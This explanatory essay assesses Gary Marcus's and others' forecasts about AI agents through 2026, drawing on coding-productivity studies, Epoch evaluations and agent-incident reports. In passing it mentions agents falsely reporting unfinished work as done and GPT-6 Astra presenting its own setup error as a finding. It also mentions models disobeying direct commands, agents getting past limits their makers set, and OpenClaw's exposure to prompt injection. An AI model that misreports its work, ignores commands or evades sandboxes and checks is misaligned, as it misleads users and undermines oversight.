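By April 2026 Marcus had a different answer to the success of agents. He called Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the LLM and argued that it supported what he had been saying for 25 years. He wrote that it was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling, and cited its leaked source code as evidence. The code was centred on a file of 3,167 lines called print.ts, much of it one big if-then structure with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. According to Marcus, Anthropic used fixed rules there because LLMs are too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right.

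Marcus said Anthropic's Claude Code was still far from perfect and called its symbolic code a mess. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarizes a public interview that year in which he repeated that AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods. He expected the remaining breakthroughs needed for AGI, such as better world models and reasoning about time and space, to take at least a decade.

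Some of his readers objected that this was ordinary software. Programs have always contained if-then rules, and by this standard ChatGPT would be neurosymbolic because it has code that checks passwords. The number of branches in a file also doesn't measure how much those branches contribute to the agent's success.

Marcus has a better case if the definition includes the tools that an agent uses. He counts running program code as a use of symbolic AI, and compilers, software tests and proof checkers all work by explicit rules. So when proponents reply that agents can repair their errors, they are relying heavily on symbolic tools. But in his 2025 essay he called LLMs the wrong foundation for agents, and in Claude Code an LLM still writes the code and chooses what to do next.

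His claim about the cause of the improvement is harder to defend. AutoGPT had a harness too, and it got very little done with GPT-4. Claude Code has both a far more elaborate harness and a better model, so comparing the two products can't show how much each change contributed. Tests that change mainly the harness or mainly the model are more useful.

Several results point to the model as the source of the improvement. Epoch AI notes that METR ran most models in the same harness, so the growth in time horizons over those years came largely from the models. When METR (2026) moved to new evaluation software and a revised set of tasks in January, its estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the earlier ranges of uncertainty. In Styles and Miller's WorkBench tests, Claude Fable 5 did far better than GPT-4 with only a plain loop similar to AutoGPT's.

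METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that assigned models to people at random. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight. Human skill contributed to these results, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agents working alone.

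Changes to the harness have had mixed effects. Benchek and colleagues tried an accounting harness that barely raised scores. But Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns from the record made models less likely to repeat their errors, and MAKER used voting to get an LLM through a million steps. Redwood Research reports that very large software projects need more than basic harnesses, but that better harnesses would not explain most of the gap between those projects and METR's tasks.

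Marcus could answer that scaling alone did not produce better models. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, larger models kept going for longer, and training models to reason before they answered also made a great difference. But that training changes the LLM itself, so it cannot support his claim that the rules in the harness made Claude Code better.

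## How the forecasts fared in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how the main forecasts had fared by early December 2026, judged by their own wording and deadlines. It leaves out the slogan "year of agents" because no result could have proved it wrong.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: the first agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Partly right for programming; no clear change in output |
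| Weil: ChatGPT will fill out forms and get reservations | End of 2025 | OpenAI released the product, but it was not dependable |
| Amodei: AI can do what a PhD student or early professional can | End of 2025 | Right for some tasks, wrong as a general claim |
| Zuckerberg: AI can "probably" work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of the code | September 2025 | Wrong |
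| Zuckerberg: AI writes most of the code for certain Meta projects | During 2026 | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Schrittwieser: models work alone for a full day | Mid-2026 | Right at a 50% success rate, wrong at a high one |
| Marcus: agents far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | End of 2025 | Right, if "reliable" means without supervision |
| Marcus: only demos | End of 2025 | Wrong |
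| Marcus: no agents for everyone or "armies" of them in companies | End of 2027 | Right so far |

### The forecasts for 2025

A year after Altman's blog post, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents had not lived up to the hype. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could already handle programming jobs with many steps. Newport found that this skill had not carried over to other work, though the industry had reason to hope it would. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

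Choosing from a menu is a large part of filling out a form, which is what Weil had promised. One bad session is little evidence of how often the product failed, but other tests of web chores went badly too. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho asked the browser agent ChatGPT Atlas to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. Atlas copied part of the article to one site and handled the footnotes badly. Ho gave a 10% chance that an AI would manage the whole job by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

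Newport counted Altman's forecast as a failure. That is a little harsh, since Altman had only said "may", and programmers were giving agents real work by the end of the year. The forecast did badly on companies' output. Even in software, where agents were strongest, later studies found much smaller gains in finished products than in code.

Taylor graded Amodei's 90 percent forecast false "in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines of code is not a relevant measure. The AI mid-level engineer that Zuckerberg had forecast did not arrive either. At the turn of the year the longest time horizon was about five hours, while a mid-level engineer is responsible for work that lasts weeks. Taylor found that forecasts about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress, but warned that people who expect dramatic change are more likely to make notable forecasts about the near future. By contrast,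 Taylor's own 2023 forecast about a word puzzle had underestimated LLMs.

Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including the one about agents. He graded them himself, and some were safe. Taylor independently confirmed the prediction about Marcus's bet with Brundage, finding that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, reading comprehension, but could not do four of them. The score covers only the list Marcus published on 1 January, so it leaves out his statement two weeks later that the year would bring only demos. He had dropped that claim by the summer, when he accepted that the big companies had released agents.

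Mowshowitz's forecast of bounded tasks and plenty of manual checking fits 2025 about as well as anything Marcus wrote, and he made it almost two years earlier.

### Whether coding was a narrow use

Programming was the obvious exception in 2025, so Marcus's main forecast may depend on whether programming is a "very narrow" use.

Programming is arguably a special case. It is one occupation, its product is text, and a computer can test much of the result. Developers may also have given agents only the easier part of the work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compared code from five coding agents, found that the maintenance problems people had feared had not yet appeared. It suggested one possible reason, which was that the people in charge assigned bounded, well-specified tasks.

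Few people, however, would call programming very narrow, since programmers work for banks, hospitals and game studios and write very different kinds of code. Marcus also had not named programming as his exception, and a forecaster who can choose the exceptions afterwards is hard to prove wrong. The best evidence that he expected programming to be an exception is his low-confidence prediction about synthetic data.

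How much this matters depends on the other vague word in the forecast, "reliable". If it means that nobody has to check the work, coding agents were unreliable too, and Marcus was right even without the exception. On Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about four minutes. If "reliable" means good enough for professionals to use every day while checking the results, coding agents were becoming reliable by the end of 2025. In that case the forecast was wrong, because programming is too broad to count as an exception.

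Marcus's examples, such as deleted databases and false reports of finished work, suggest that he meant the stricter standard, so the table counts this forecast in his favor. But many readers thought he was predicting that agents would be of little use, which is a stronger claim than that they would still need supervision.

### Coding agents in 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who changed their view of agents in this period. On a podcast in October 2025 he said the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that "Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate name than the year of the agent. In January 2026 he wrote that in November he had written about 80% of his code by hand with autocomplete and left the rest to agents, and that by December the proportions had reversed. He still advised people to watch the agents closely when they cared about the code.

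Karpathy changed his mind about agents that program under supervision, but he did not retract his estimate that agents able to do an employee's job were a long way off. Both positions are consistent with what researchers measured in 2026.

The largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), distinguishes code from finished software. It combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not. The tools came in three generations, and the effects below are cumulative.

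| Tools adopted | Increase in commits (saved changes to code) |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Plus interactive coding agents | 140% |
| Plus autonomous coding agents | 180% |

Commits rose 180%, but projects rose only 50% and releases only 30%, so each release took roughly twice as many commits as before. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

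Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks elsewhere in the process, where people still have to decide what to build and whether it is ready. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which is close to zero. At zero, the two would have to be used in fixed proportions, and extra AI would be useless without extra human effort.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, found a similar result inside companies. They studied 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams. A preliminary version of their paper found faster coding with no apparent loss of quality, but no significant increase in the number of features shipped. One of Jellyfish's suggested explanations is that firms give AI low-risk work, such as old bugs and maintenance. That would fit Marcus's prediction,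 made with medium confidence, that companies would remain tentative.

Neither study shows that agents write bad code. A team with a perfectly reliable agent could still wait weeks for a design decision. But unreliability does cause one of the bottlenecks, code review, because people have to check code they don't trust.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double the number of changes they merged into the code, which they did ten months later. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. Developers chose how much to use AI, so the study can't determine how large its effect was. The flat rate is still some evidence against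 Marcus's objection, because less careful human review should have let more errors through if the agents were making many.

Averages also hide large differences between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that the odds of a project later reverting a change were half the baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. Claude Code's changes were typically about eight times as large as the other agents', which makes a fair comparison difficult.

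Google has strong reasons to reduce human involvement in coding, but Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt, that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Agents completed the other 12% or so on their own. DeepMind also saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In an interview a month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The 88% figure does not contradict him, because AI can contribute a great deal to work that people still direct, but his account is hard to reconcile with the lab's report of no significant speed-up.

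### Agents without supervision in 2026

In all of these studies people worked alongside the agents, whereas Epoch AI tested how well models deliver finished work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that the organisation's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

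Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failed task, because an editor would reject or revise every submission. One of the failures closely resembles what Marcus describes, with an early mistake leading to a false conclusion at the end of the job. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

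The next round came in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, at about 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in under a month while OpenAI's did not change. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to find and repair its own mistakes.

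The zero pass rate understates what AI could do, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the evaluation after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. If an evaluation drops every task that a model masters, it will keep showing failure no matter how many tasks agents take over.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a broader sample of work, 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Human judges decide whether an agent's version is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also had better harnesses,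 so the models alone may not account for the increase. Progress was fast, but the best of these agents still produced substandard work on more than four-fifths of the projects.

The reasons agents fail may be changing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) called the model "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He wrote that its gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made them harder to describe. That description fits the cluttered graphics that Epoch's testers complained about better than the misread experiment. Where it is accurate, Marcus's forecast holds for a different reason from the one he gave, because a lack of taste or judgment does not build up over the steps of a task as simple errors do.

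Schrittwieser's forecast that models would work alone for a full day by mid-2026 can now be graded, at least provisionally. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, which meets the forecast if half the attempts may fail. But an employer would care about reliability, and the model was reliable on too few of the longest tasks to meet the forecast in that sense.

Marcus's longer forecast, that agents would not be doing a huge fraction of all knowledge work in 2025, 2026 or 2027, has been right so far, with one year left. He made an exception for narrow uses. Since then, agents have completed large software projects and formal mathematical proofs, and they have come close to mastering routine email and calendar tasks in tests. Each of these is narrower than knowledge work as a whole, but together they cover much more than the scattered niches his wording suggests.

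### OpenClaw and the call for a recall

In February 2026 Marcus also returned to his original subject, the danger of agents, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*. OpenClaw was a free personal assistant that ran on the user's own computer, and one enthusiastic journalist had connected it to Gmail, a note-taking program, the speakers and the lights. Marcus called it "eerily similar" to AutoGPT and repeated his 2023 warning to the Senate. He expected it to hallucinate and to report unfinished tasks as done, but he was more worried about security. A user might give it access to passwords and everything else on the machine, and an attacker could then take control through prompt injection. Marcus said he seldom gave advice about particular products, but he told anyone who cared about privacy or security not to use OpenClaw.

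In the same post, Marcus wrote that AutoGPT had "mercifully" died a quick death before it caused too much chaos, because it didn't work remotely reliably and people lost patience. So its unreliability had limited the danger. An agent that works fairly well is a greater risk, because people keep using it and trust it with more.

By the autumn his concern had spread from one product to the whole industry. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relayed an Axios report that agents had been involved in tens of thousands of incidents in which they did something nobody intended, most with no known real-world harm. On 10 October, after a further report about Anthropic, Marcus (2026) wrote in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that the current generation of agents "simply cannot be trusted". He compared them to a car with defective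 brakes and called on the Trump administration to impose a recall until companies could fix them. On 24 November, in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) asked the companies to withdraw the agents voluntarily first, and said they should not release a new model without internal agreement that it was safe.

Marcus treats the incidents as more of what he had predicted, and he has a fair claim to that. In 2025, he warned that deploying LLMs as agents was an accident waiting to happen, when he wrote about Anthropic experiments in which models often disobeyed direct commands. He had earlier argued that agents lack the common sense to do a job properly, and he now argues that they also lack the common sense to refrain from harm. The difference between misunderstanding an instruction and ignoring it matters little to a company deciding whether to give an agent its passwords.

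But Marcus's main argument in 2025 was about small errors that add up until a task fails. An agent that gets past a limit its makers set has instead done something difficult that nobody wanted, perhaps over many steps. His forecasts for 2025, which described brittle demos and endless hype, gave little reason to expect such capable agents by the end of 2026. His Senate testimony comes closer, because in it he assumed that the technology would work.

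The incidents show both the untrustworthiness Marcus predicted and a capability he did not expect from such systems so soon. In November he wrote that what mattered was whether people could control the models and whether the models had internet access, not whether they were "powerful". But by his own account, AutoGPT had internet access and did little damage because it could do so little, which suggests that power matters too.

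In proposing a recall, Marcus did not say which agents count as open-ended, and Claude Code, which he had praised in April, can use the internet too. Taking products off the market would also not prevent incidents during a company's own testing, where some of them occurred, according to Anthropic's report. The measures he suggested in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* are more relevant to those incidents. He asked for industry standards that would change over time and would require companies to monitor their agents and check that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep an agent off the internet, work.

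In a related objection, a reader who commented on the November post argued that developers can limit what an agent does by putting checks in the harness, since the harness, not the LLM, runs the tools. The reader conceded that these checks would not remove the risk. This approach is close to the fixed rules around a neural network that Marcus himself prefers, and it would let companies restrict agents without withdrawing them.
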